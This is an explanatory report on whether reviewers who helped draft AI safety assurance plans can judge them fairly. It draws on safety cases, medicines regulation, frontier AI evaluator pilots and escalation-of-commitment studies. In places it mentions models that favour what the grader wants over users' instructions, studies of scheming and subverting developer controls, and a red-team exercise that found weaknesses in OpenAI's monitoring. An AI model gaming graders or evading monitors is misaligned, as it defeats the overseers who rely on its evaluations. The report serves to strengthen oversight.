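# Reviewers' commitment to assurance plans they helped write

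## What it means to agree a plan first and judge it later

In industries where one failure can kill many people, such as nuclear power, aviation and rail, a developer often has to convince somebody else that a system is safe enough before it goes into use. A common way to do this, especially in Britain, is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), dates its formal introduction there to 1965. Since 2024 researchers have tried to apply the method to frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still treated safety cases as an aspiration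 in September 2026, but by November its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) counted them among the company's new processes.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case: an objective (say, that risk stays below some level), arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer must show otherwise.

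*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches how this could work for hacking. A developer might want to claim that a model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer picks practice hacking exercises that stand in for real attacks, estimates how people of different skill would do on them, sets a score that the model must not exceed, and runs the model. This is an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it could not do the harm even without safeguards. But a low score supports that conclusion only if several other claims are also true. The exercises must resemble real attacks, the chosen score must mark a real difference in usefulness to an attacker, and the testers must have brought out the model's full ability. A defeater is a specific reason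 why such a claim might be false or insufficiently supported.

An assurance plan is a document, agreed before the results exist, that sets out the tests and arguments the developer will use to show that the system is acceptably safe. The evaluation plan is the part that specifies the tests, how to run them, and what results would count for or against safety. The reviewer is a person or body outside the development team that judges whether the plan, the argument and the evidence are adequate. The reviewer may be a regulator, a hired assessor, or a separate team in the same company.

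### From first draft to verdict

In the ordinary sequence that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, the reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. Sometimes the reviewer and the decision-maker are the same body. Agreeing a plan first involves the reviewer twice. The developer drafts the plan, the reviewer responds, and the two agree on a text. The developer then runs the tests, or pays somebody else to run them. Finally, the reviewer judges the results and whether they are enough.

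Medicines regulators have a well-documented version of this. A company planning a trial can send the European Medicines Agency (EMA) specific questions with its own proposed answers, according to the agency's *Scientific advice and protocol assistance*. Two members of a working party each assemble a team and write a report. They may call the company in, particularly if they disagree with its plan and want to propose another. A committee then adopts the final advice, which binds neither side. When the company later applies to sell the medicine, the agency is supposed to judge the evidence on its merits, whatever it advised before.

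British safety engineers have a similar rule. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) is written for independent safety assessors (ISAs), the outside reviewers of safety cases. An "ISA plan" is the assessor's own work programme, not an assurance plan. The guidance lets assessors look at drafts, but their conclusions about a draft only inform the assessment of the final version and are not part of it.

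Under both rules, the reviewer is supposed to make the final judgement afresh. The rules do not show whether people can do that with a plan they helped to write, which is a question about behaviour.

### Why reviewers come in early

The most obvious reason to agree a plan first is to avoid badly designed trials, which expose patients to risk without producing usable results. EMA gives this as one of its grounds for offering advice. CenterWatch's *EMA scientific advice leads to higher success rates, shorter assessment times* reports an EMA analysis of applications decided between 2008 and 2012, in which two out of three programmes submitted for advice had trial designs too poor to support an assessment. Applications succeeded 84% of the time when the design was acceptable from the start, 86% when the company corrected a deficient design as advised, and 41% when it left the deficiency uncorrected.

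Those numbers are good evidence for early advice, but they do not come from an experiment. Companies that take advice may also be better at developing medicines. And since EMA both advised on the trials and assessed the applications, part of the gap could come from assessors going easier on designs their own agency had recommended. The comparison cannot separate the effect of such leniency from the benefit of a better trial.

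Time is another reason to involve reviewers early. The ISA Working Group warns that an assessor's negative findings may force changes to a system or its safety case with very little time left to make them. It advises assessors to raise concerns with the developer as early as possible. Feakins and colleagues go further and argue that a safety case should accompany a system from the start of development to its retirement. They criticise much of the AI work for writing the justification after the model is finished, and they fear "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already taken. A reviewer who joins only at the end has little chance of preventing that.

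Agreeing a plan first fixes the standard before anyone knows the score. A developer who has already seen a result of 12% can easily find reasons why 20% was always the sensible limit. Goemans and colleagues list a related defeater, which is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) recommends settling capability thresholds, the levels at which a capability counts as dangerous, in the design phase, because a dispute then does far less damage than one during the final assessment.

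Fixing the standard in advance stops the developer from changing it after the results are in, but it also gives the reviewer a respectable reason to refuse to correct a standard that was wrong from the start.

### Degrees of co-authorship

Co-authorship, for present purposes, is any part in shaping the plan beyond reading it. It comes in degrees.

- Commenting: the reviewer points out a gap or an unclear passage and leaves the remedy to the developer.
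- Suggesting: the reviewer proposes a particular change, such as a harder set of tasks or a lower threshold. EMA does this when it puts forward an alternative development plan.
- Drafting: the reviewer writes some of the text, perhaps the section on how to run the tests.
- Approving: the reviewer accepts the final text as adequate. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* describes a formal version, in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a trial's sponsor reach agreement on the design and size of a study that could support marketing approval.

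Reviewers' involvement in a plan can't be ranked on a single scale. A senior official may approve a plan without writing any of it, while a junior specialist drafts half of it and has no say in the approval. The official has to answer for a decision and the specialist for a piece of work, which may well produce different kinds of attachment. It therefore helps to record what each reviewer did, not only that they were involved.

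### Three findings a reviewer may have to make

When the results come in, there are three quite different ways in which a reviewer might have to disappoint the developer.

If the plan set a limit of 20% and the model scored 26%, the developer cannot make the claim. This result doesn't reflect badly on the reviewer who helped write the plan, and if anything it shows that the plan was a real test.

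The plan may have been inadequate when both sides signed it. In that case, the developer could do everything it promised and get the results it hoped for, and those results still would not support the conclusion. Perhaps the tasks were too unlike real attacks, or nobody thought to require a serious attempt to draw out the model's abilities.

Or the plan may have been adequate given what anyone could reasonably have known at the time, but circumstances have since changed. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case allows for this. It includes a margin for a year's expected improvement in prompting (how users word their instructions to a model) and in the software built around the model. Once improvements have used up that margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

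Having helped write a plan matters most directly when a reviewer must decide whether it was ever sufficient. A reviewer who finds that the plan has been overtaken can truthfully say that the earlier judgement was sound when made, but one who finds that it was insufficient from the outset has to admit that the judgement was wrong on the information available at the time. The results are also unlikely to expose the flaw, because a test with a blind spot tends to produce a pass. The reviewer therefore has to look for it just when everyone else is relieved.

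Reviewers can also avoid admitting that a plan was inadequate from the start by saying that later developments overtook it. Either description leads to a revised plan, and "nobody could have known" spares everybody's feelings. But if the plan was inadequate from the start, every other system that passed under it needs a second look.

### Telling reviewer commitment from other biases

Reviewer commitment occurs when helping to write a plan makes a reviewer reluctant to find it inadequate. Auditors use the term "self-review threat" for the risk that people will not judge their own earlier work objectively. Psychologists have proposed several causes of such reluctance, including a need to justify past decisions, a biased reading of new evidence and a fondness for one's own work. Habli and colleagues are sympathetic to safety cases, but they consider confirmation bias (favouring evidence for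 what one already believes) a credible objection to them. They also find very little research on whether safety cases improve safety.

Reviewers' financial interests are a separate problem from their commitment to plans they helped write. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That would reduce the financial interest but not the commitment. An evaluator who lives on a charity's grant and proposed the 20% threshold last spring would still have a reason to defend it.

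Familiarity with the developer is harder to separate from commitment to the plan, since writing a plan together is one way people become familiar. A reviewer who has come to like and trust a developer's staff will probably go easy on whatever they submit, including plans the reviewer didn't help write. A reviewer who is committed to a particular plan goes easy on that plan, and would presumably do so even if a different company adopted it.

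A reviewer may also pass a weak plan twice through plain error, because he or she lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong with it. An equally skilled fresh reviewer, meaning a qualified one who had no part in writing the plan, would then miss the flaw about as often. The fact that co-authors overlook defects in their own plans therefore proves little unless they overlook more of them than fresh reviewers with the same information and ability. They could conceivably overlook fewer, because someone who sat through the drafting knows where the compromises are.

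### An invented example

Suppose a developer and a reviewer agree on a plan for testing a new model on 40 dangerous tasks. If the model's average score over repeated runs is under 20%, the result will support a claim of inability. The model scores 12%. Then somebody finds a better way of prompting it, and its score on the same tasks rises to 31%. The plan had not required anyone to try that method.

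The model has passed under the plan as written. The 31% score does not prove that the model is dangerous, but it removes the support that the 12% figure seemed to give. The reviewers still have to decide whether the plan was insufficient or whether later events made it outdated.

Even if the prompting method did not exist when the two sides signed, the better finding is that the plan was never sufficient, not that it was overtaken. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, include in their standard inability argument the premise that the developer's method, in their case further training on the tasks, reliably brings out what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues say that the most demanding standard of testing involves repeated rounds of better prompts, added tools and further training, until further effort stops helping. They also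 suggest cautious thresholds to cover improvements that testers have missed, much as Buhl and colleagues suggest a margin. The invented plan had no such requirement, and its 20% line left too little room for missed improvements. The two sides may not have expected this particular prompt, but they could have foreseen that some better prompt would turn up.

A reviewer who helped write the plan could answer an objection based on a new method in several ways: ordinary users may never discover the method, the developer kept to the agreed conditions, and changing the standard now would be unfair because it was agreed early to prevent later changes. The last reply has some merit as a complaint about the developer's treatment, but it has no bearing on what the model can do. A fresh reviewer might raise all of these points too, so raising them doesn't prove bias. Reviewer commitment would show up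 as a difference in judgment, with people who helped write the plan finding the replies more persuasive than equally well-informed people who did not.

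## Where frontier AI reviewers take part in writing the plan

In the main arrangements for reviewing frontier AI in late 2026, reviewers more often shape part of the work than agree on one complete plan with the developer, as the reviewer in the invented example does. They recommend changes to a developer's test method, comment on a draft risk report and then review the revised version, or negotiate the scope of an investigation that they then carry out. Companies and evaluators have published a fair amount about access, confidentiality and money, but it is harder to find out whether someone who helped design a test may also judge it.

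The question matters in practice because evaluation plans in this field stand a good chance of proving inadequate. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. He finds it very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

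### Government testers

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and work with the companies on evaluation and risk reduction. It would also work with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June release and shared the results with the US institute.

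That feedback could create a self-review problem. An institute that suggests a safeguard and later tests the model is partly testing its own idea. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described evaluation to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before the developer decides on release. A tester who stays for the whole cycle will have influenced some of the fixes. FedScoop doesn't mention any separation between the staff who advise and the staff who test.

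In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a collection of companies' answers about their safety practices, OpenAI described how the American and British institutes tested its o3 model. OpenAI gave both institutes early access to versions saved during development and to the final launch candidates. The American institute tested for cyber and biological capabilities, and the British one covered cyber and chemical risks, among others. In its answer, OpenAI did not say who designed the tests or who decided what score would be worrying.

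### Advice on a developer's own tests

Authorship is much clearer with gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released for anyone to download and modify. To find out how dangerous the models could become if an attacker trained them further, OpenAI did the hostile training itself (adversarial fine-tuning). Because this takes a lot of resources, it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work themselves. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared records of the evaluation runs and details of the fine-tuning with the assessors and collected their structured recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

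These assessors suggested changes, while OpenAI did the writing and made the decisions. If the procedure later proved too weak, outsiders could use the published record to see whose recommendations OpenAI had adopted and whose it had rejected. That would be useful because an assessor whose recommendation was adopted might feel some need to defend the procedure, while one whose recommendation was rejected would have good reason to speak up.

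Developers also influence how outside testers design their tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends ways of designing outside evaluations and criticises older ones for treating models as mere chatbots. A month later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks that METR maintains. METR (2026) discloses that OpenAI supplied a guide for setting up the software that lets the model work as a coding agent, so OpenAI influenced the test conditions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication.

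METR nevertheless warned in that post that its measurement depended heavily on choices in its own analysis. So people who build a test can be frank about its weaknesses. Frankness was probably easier for METR than it would be for a reviewer who had already told a developer that passing the test would be enough.

### METR's reviews of risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports set out its arguments about how much danger its models pose, and they serve much the same purpose as safety cases. METR reviews them, so the author and the reviewer are different organisations, at least on the first reading.

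In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic also shared a draft review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, so METR could read an internal verdict before completing its own.

The 2026 reviews had more than one round. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and then a second version that it received on 3 March. It expected the public text to be similar in content to the second version. METR (2026) also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development, which covers the danger that a model could do the work of AI researchers, and then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. In both cases it promised a further review if the public text contained changes that affected its opinion.

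METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on evidence from its previous review, including answers to more than two dozen questions. Reusing that evidence is efficient, but repeated rounds can turn a reviewer into a contributor. If Anthropic adds a passage because METR found a gap, METR has to judge in its next review whether its own request was the right one. Each pair of reviews comes with an appendix on the process and the differences between the two, so readers can trace what changed.

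METR went on to review two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, publishing the reviews on 20 October and 5 November. A reviewer who accepted an argument in February might conclude in November that it had never been good enough. That would be awkward for METR even though it drafted none of the argument, because it would be correcting its own published opinion as well as Anthropic's report.

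### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Later that month, leaders of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR.

Anthropic's first detailed terms came in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material.

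METR helped shape this kind of arrangement. The day before the announcement, it published a proposal asking developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. But an evaluator could secure all of these working conditions without having any say in what score counts as safe.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. It plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, published a pilot review of the previous risk report and is now reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, that covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Reuters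 does not report whether Faculty would design tests for Anthropic's own use. If Faculty did, and later assessed a risk report that relied on those tests, it would be judging its own work.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In the announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI says it developed protocols "with input from the assessors". Each engagement starts from an agreed scope. The assessors therefore had some part in writing the rules, although OpenAI does not say which assessors contributed to which provisions.

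METR will look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the model's developers did not intend) in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outcomes over others. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can revise its experiments as it goes, so it can correct a poor choice of test without first persuading OpenAI to reopen an agreed list of tests.

OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. That proposal is public, which may help METR later because it can say that the scope was insufficient without contradicting itself.

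METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the company's monitoring, but they have yet to settle its scope. In an exercise METR reported in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. If METR advises on the repairs, the next assessment will partly test METR's own advice.

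Apollo Research has a longer history with the subject it will assess. A team of six will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the pilot builds on earlier joint work, in which Apollo stress-tested training that OpenAI had designed to prevent scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developers did not intend. The joint work also found that models can increasingly favour what the grader wants over users' instructions as reinforcement learning goes on, an unflattering result for OpenAI. Apollo's earlier role was therefore fairly adversarial, and a reviewer who has found faults in a method has different things to defend from one who helped write it.

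OpenAI says Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not incentivise subversion. Apollo lists the same topics as open questions, beginning with whether training incentivises subversion. The two organisations evidently agreed on what to examine, but it is unclear who proposed the four topics or who chose to state them as claims.

Transluce has the clearest division of labour. OpenAI wrote its internal alignment evaluations, and Transluce will spend six weeks from early December judging their scope and quality. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises insights for both the company and the public, and the two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. If OpenAI rewrites its evaluations on Transluce's advice over the winter, the second assessment would cover tests Transluce had helped improve.

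Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is closest to being part of the development team. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Goodfire's plan to "debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment." To thezvi, this looks a lot like contract work. It is fine to help a developer fix its models, but somebody else ought to judge whether the fixes worked.

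Most criticism of the pilots has been about access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and scope. Such bargaining might also affect the auditors' later judgement, because a team that has worked hard to win a slightly wider scope may be reluctant to say that it was still too narrow.

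Publication rules could make that announcement even harder. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. To show that a plan was inadequate from the start, an assessor may need to show what its drafters knew at the time, and conversations with employees are an obvious source. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

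### Safety cases for training

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. They apply to reinforcement learning but not to later deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

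Some of the guidelines would form part of an evaluation plan. For instance, OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress. Somebody has to choose those thresholds, and somebody has to decide later whether they were strict enough.

The writer and the reviewer of a safety case may well both work at OpenAI. According to its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before outside release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and the board's safety committee may oversee them. It is unclear who writes each safety case and whether that person can take part in the review. OpenAI says the outside assessments complement its safety cases, which suggests that the assessors will examine parts of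 the evidence without approving any case as a whole.

| Arrangement | Who drafts the plan or argument | Who agrees it | Who judges the result | Rule against doing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US government testing | Unclear | The institutes and developers collaborate | The institutes assess; the developer decides on release | Unclear |
| Outside advice on gpt-oss | OpenAI, with assessors' suggestions | OpenAI | OpenAI, with assessors reviewing methods and results | Unclear |
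| METR's reviews of risk reports | Anthropic | No joint approval; METR reviews successive versions | METR gives a published opinion | Unclear |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Unclear | Anthropic and each evaluator negotiate terms | The evaluator, subject to publication limits | Reported conditions concern money |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Varies; METR sets priorities within its run | OpenAI and each assessor agree the scope | The assessor, subject to publication limits | Conflict rules exist; their reach over design work is unclear |
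| OpenAI's safety cases | Apparently OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's safety review, with possible board oversight | Unclear |

### Rules on money and rules on earlier work

The independence conditions easiest to find are about money. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic expects its evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares and receiving no funding. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture seem to conflict with that expectation. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing costs, equipment and workspace.

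Such conditions do not address a reviewer's commitment to the plan, and the White House wording does not settle the matter either. "External" rules out employees, and people usually take "independent" to mean free of the company's money and control, so an outside adviser who suggested half the tests could still count as both.

OpenAI's rules may reach further. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for conflicts of interest, but Transluce does not explain whether earlier work on the evaluations would count as a conflict. OpenAI has much less reason to exclude someone who already likes the plan than someone who might leak its secrets.

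The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually makes people wait before they move between a company and the body that assesses it. A rule of that kind would apply to a former OpenAI employee who had drafted the plan, but not to an outside assessor who had contributed to it.

A rule on prior involvement would have to specify whether it applied to individuals or organisations. The choice would make a considerable difference because METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, works inside Anthropic, and assesses both training and monitoring at OpenAI. If the rule covered organisations, helping with one round of tests could disqualify METR from the next, whereas a rule covering individuals would allow METR to send someone who had not been involved.

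## Responsibility for an earlier decision

Keeping people away from plans they have worked on would deprive a review team of some of its best-informed members, so it is worth finding out how much earlier involvement changes a person's judgement. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a related problem called escalation of commitment, in which people persist with a failing course of action, typically more so when they were responsible for choosing it. Most of these studies used imaginary companies and money.

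A manager funds one product rather than another, and the results come in below expectations, though not so far below that giving up is the obvious answer. Dropping the product would mean admitting a mistake, while spending more keeps alive the hope that the choice was right. So the manager spends more, and if the results are bad again, has a larger decision to defend. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, describes this as a cycle, which can develop because people who suffer a setback can often hope to recover the loss by committing still more. Brockner (1992) counts time and even people's self-identities, as well as money, among the things they invest.

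In *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt describe typical escalation situations as ambiguous and cite findings that people escalate less once they have unmistakable evidence of failure. A reviewer who sees a score of 26% against an agreed limit of 20% has that sort of evidence. It is much less clear whether 20% was ever a sensible limit, which gives a reviewer who wants to persist more room to do so.

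Researchers usually can't say how much money a manager should put into a struggling product, so they compare people who made the original choice with people who inherited it. If the people who made the choice persist more, researchers treat the difference as escalation. Comparing reviewers who helped write an assurance plan with reviewers who didn't would measure reviewer commitment in the same way.

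### Why people persist

The best-known explanation, self-justification, comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs clash, such as "I am good at my job" and "I picked the product that is losing money". Investing more in the product eases the discomfort because it lets them keep treating the original choice as sound. If this explanation is right, a reviewer would be reluctant to condemn a plan they helped write even if nobody else knew they had worked on it.

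Loss framing is a different idea that comes from prospect theory, which describes how people choose under risk. People who see themselves as already losing tend to take bigger gambles than people who don't. A manager who made the investment experiences the bad results as a loss and gambles to win it back. A successor took no part in the original decision, so does not see the situation as a loss and has less reason to gamble.

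People may also persist to save face. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested whether persistence signals trustworthiness. They ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. People trusted decision makers who stuck to a bad decision, and those decision makers were in fact more trustworthy. Someone who persists may therefore gain trust by it. But the decision makers persisted about as often in private as in public, which counts against the idea that people persist only when somebody is watching. The researchers suggest that people may have already internalized how others would judge them, in which case privacy would make little difference.

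A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve pride, is that people who choose an option generally prefer it and may go on preferring it after bad news. In support, Schultze and colleagues cite work by Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), which found that people responsible for a decision tend to favour the option they chose, while people who inherit a decision have no systematic preference for it. If preference is the main cause, a newcomer who would have picked the same option may be just as slow to drop it. Replacing a plan's co-author with a new reviewer who shares the same views about testing would then make little difference.

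### Staw's experiment and attempts to repeat it

The research began with *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which 240 business students played the part of a company's financial decision maker. The company's income was falling, and it could give an extra $10 million to only one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves and briefly wrote down their reasons. Others learned that somebody else had already chosen. All the students then saw figures for the next five years, in which the funded division had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions however they liked.

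The students gave the funded division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. They gave far less to a failing division they had inherited. Since everyone in the failure condition saw the same kind of results, the difference must have come from making the choice or from something that went with it, such as writing down the reasons.

*Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) tested 257 undergraduates and concluded that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation, but that neither is necessary for it. People can therefore persist with a decision they had no part in, so a reviewer who didn't help write an assurance plan may still be too committed to it.

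Researchers had proposed so many causes of escalation that Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) compared them, and the theories behind them, in a meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*. A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies. This works well for comparing causes but less well for measuring the strength of an effect, because journals tend to prefer positive findings and that preference can bias the combined results. Direct replications of the original experiment are a better guide to the effect's strength.

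The clearest failure to replicate Staw's finding comes from Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), who translated his scenario into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people. Participants put more money into divisions that had done well, but whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference, even after bad results. Their skill with numbers and their tendency to question their first intuition did not help predict their investments either.

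The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference between two groups (about a quarter of a standard deviation). But responsibility should matter when people receive bad news, and only half the participants did, so the test of Staw's main finding had less statistical power than the full sample would provide.

The replication by Białek and colleagues also left out the step in which participants wrote down why they had chosen a division, because Staw's hypothesis doesn't involve written reasons and writing them might improve people's memory of the case. Leaving it out is a fair way to isolate responsibility, but it makes the experiment less like reviewing, since someone who approves an assurance plan will often have to explain why. Schultze and colleagues kept the written reasons and found that participants responsible for the earlier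 decision reinvested more in three of four experiments. The written reasons may explain why the two teams' results differed, although neither team tested this directly.

Results from other replication attempts are also split. FORRT's online entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists two replications of Staw's experiment, one failed and one mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered project not included in that entry, reports partial support for Staw. Białek and colleagues mention earlier work in which escalation appeared in simulated management decisions but not in a marketing setting, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

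Responsibility for an earlier decision probably makes some people persist with it under some conditions. The evidence is too uneven to predict how any particular reviewer will behave, and it does not justify treating every co-author as compromised.

### Searching for evidence and weighing it

Most escalation experiments give people some disappointing figures and ask for a decision. Reviewers have far more evidence, and responsibility could affect either what evidence they look for or how they interpret it. Many researchers believed that people responsible for an earlier decision look for evidence in their own favour. Schultze and colleagues traced this belief largely to one experiment by Conlon and Parks (1987), which had only 12 people in each condition. People responsible for a failure asked for information about the project's past, and Conlon and Parks interpreted this as a search for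 excuses.

Those people most often requested the item on the company's research projects over five years and why they had succeeded or failed. When Schultze and colleagues asked a separate group to rate the items, that group rated this one the most useful for making a good decision. People who asked for it may simply have wanted to know what had gone wrong.

Schultze and colleagues then ran four experiments with students at the University of Göttingen, using versions of Staw's scenario. Reinvestment in the table is the average amount, in millions of euros, that participants put into the failing division. The evaluation score compares a participant's ratings of the expert reports' credibility, relevance and professional competence with ratings by people who had no decision to make. A score above zero means the participant leaned towards reinvesting.

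| Experiment | Participants | How they got the evidence | Did responsibility bias the search? | Evaluation score: responsible / not | Reinvestment: responsible / not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 269 | Chose two items but never got to read them | No | Not measured | 3.74 / 3.60, out of 8 |
| 2 | 204 | Chose up to six of 12 reports | No | Not measured | 10.00 / 8.56, out of 20 |
| 3 | 164 | Chose four of eight reports | No | +0.40 / −0.01 | 11.48 / 8.66, out of 20 |
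| 4 | 204 | Received four reports from the experimenters | No search | +0.17 / −0.31 | 10.05 / 7.74, out of 20 |

People responsible for the original decision did not avoid bad news about it. In the first experiment, they could choose between experts who defended the decision and experts who criticised it, and 61% of those responsible for a failure chose a critic. In the second, Schultze and colleagues increased the pressure by telling them that a scientific conference presentation would show their photograph alongside their decisions. They still chose about as many reports against reinvesting as for it.

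In the third experiment, people who had chosen the division rated reports that favoured more money somewhat higher, or reports that opposed it somewhat lower, than people who had inherited that choice. The gap of 0.41 is small on a scale from 0 to 10, but it is about four-tenths of a standard deviation. When Schultze and colleagues controlled for these ratings, the link between responsibility and reinvestment shrank by about a third. The rest presumably had other causes, such as a continuing preference for the original choice.

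Schultze and colleagues suggest that people may search fairly and then judge unfairly because a balanced search is easier than balanced judgement. Anyone can pick three reports from each side and feel objective. But people pay more attention to reports that contradict what they think, so they find more weaknesses in those reports. Earlier research suggests that they may do this without noticing.

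#### When somebody else supplies the evidence

The fourth experiment is the closest to a review. The experimenters gave everyone four expert reports, two in favour of reinvesting and two against, and made some strong and others deliberately weak. One weak report drew conclusions about a German company from markets in Mongolia and Tibet. People who received both strong and weak reports rated the strong ones higher 85% of the time. Report quality also changed how much people invested, so the ratings weren't just excuses for a decision they had already made.

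The people who had chosen the division judged the case for reinvesting more favorably than the people who hadn't, and the gap was no smaller when the reports were strong.

A reviewer of a frontier AI system is in a similar position. The developer supplies the test results and the argument, and perhaps an outside critic supplies objections. Since the reviewer does little searching, the absence of bias in the search offers little reassurance. Requiring a file with evidence on both sides wouldn't solve the problem, because participants in the fourth experiment had one. A reviewer who helped write the plan could read every objection, truthfully say so, and still give the objections slightly too little weight.

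It is less clear who was biased. In the fourth experiment, the scores of responsible people did not differ significantly from neutral, whereas people who had inherited the decision leaned towards withdrawal. Schultze and colleagues reply that their neutral readers already rated the reports against reinvesting slightly higher. Correcting for that gives scores of roughly +0.39 and −0.09, much as in the third experiment. The neutral readers' preference was not statistically significant, so the correction is debatable.

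The gap between the groups is 0.48 with or without the correction. But without it, it was the newcomers who departed from neutral, perhaps because they found it easy to be hard on someone else's choice. A fresh reviewer might be similarly hard on an inherited plan. If a fresh reviewer and a co-author disagree about an objection, someone still has to work out who is right.

### Supervisors who rate people they chose

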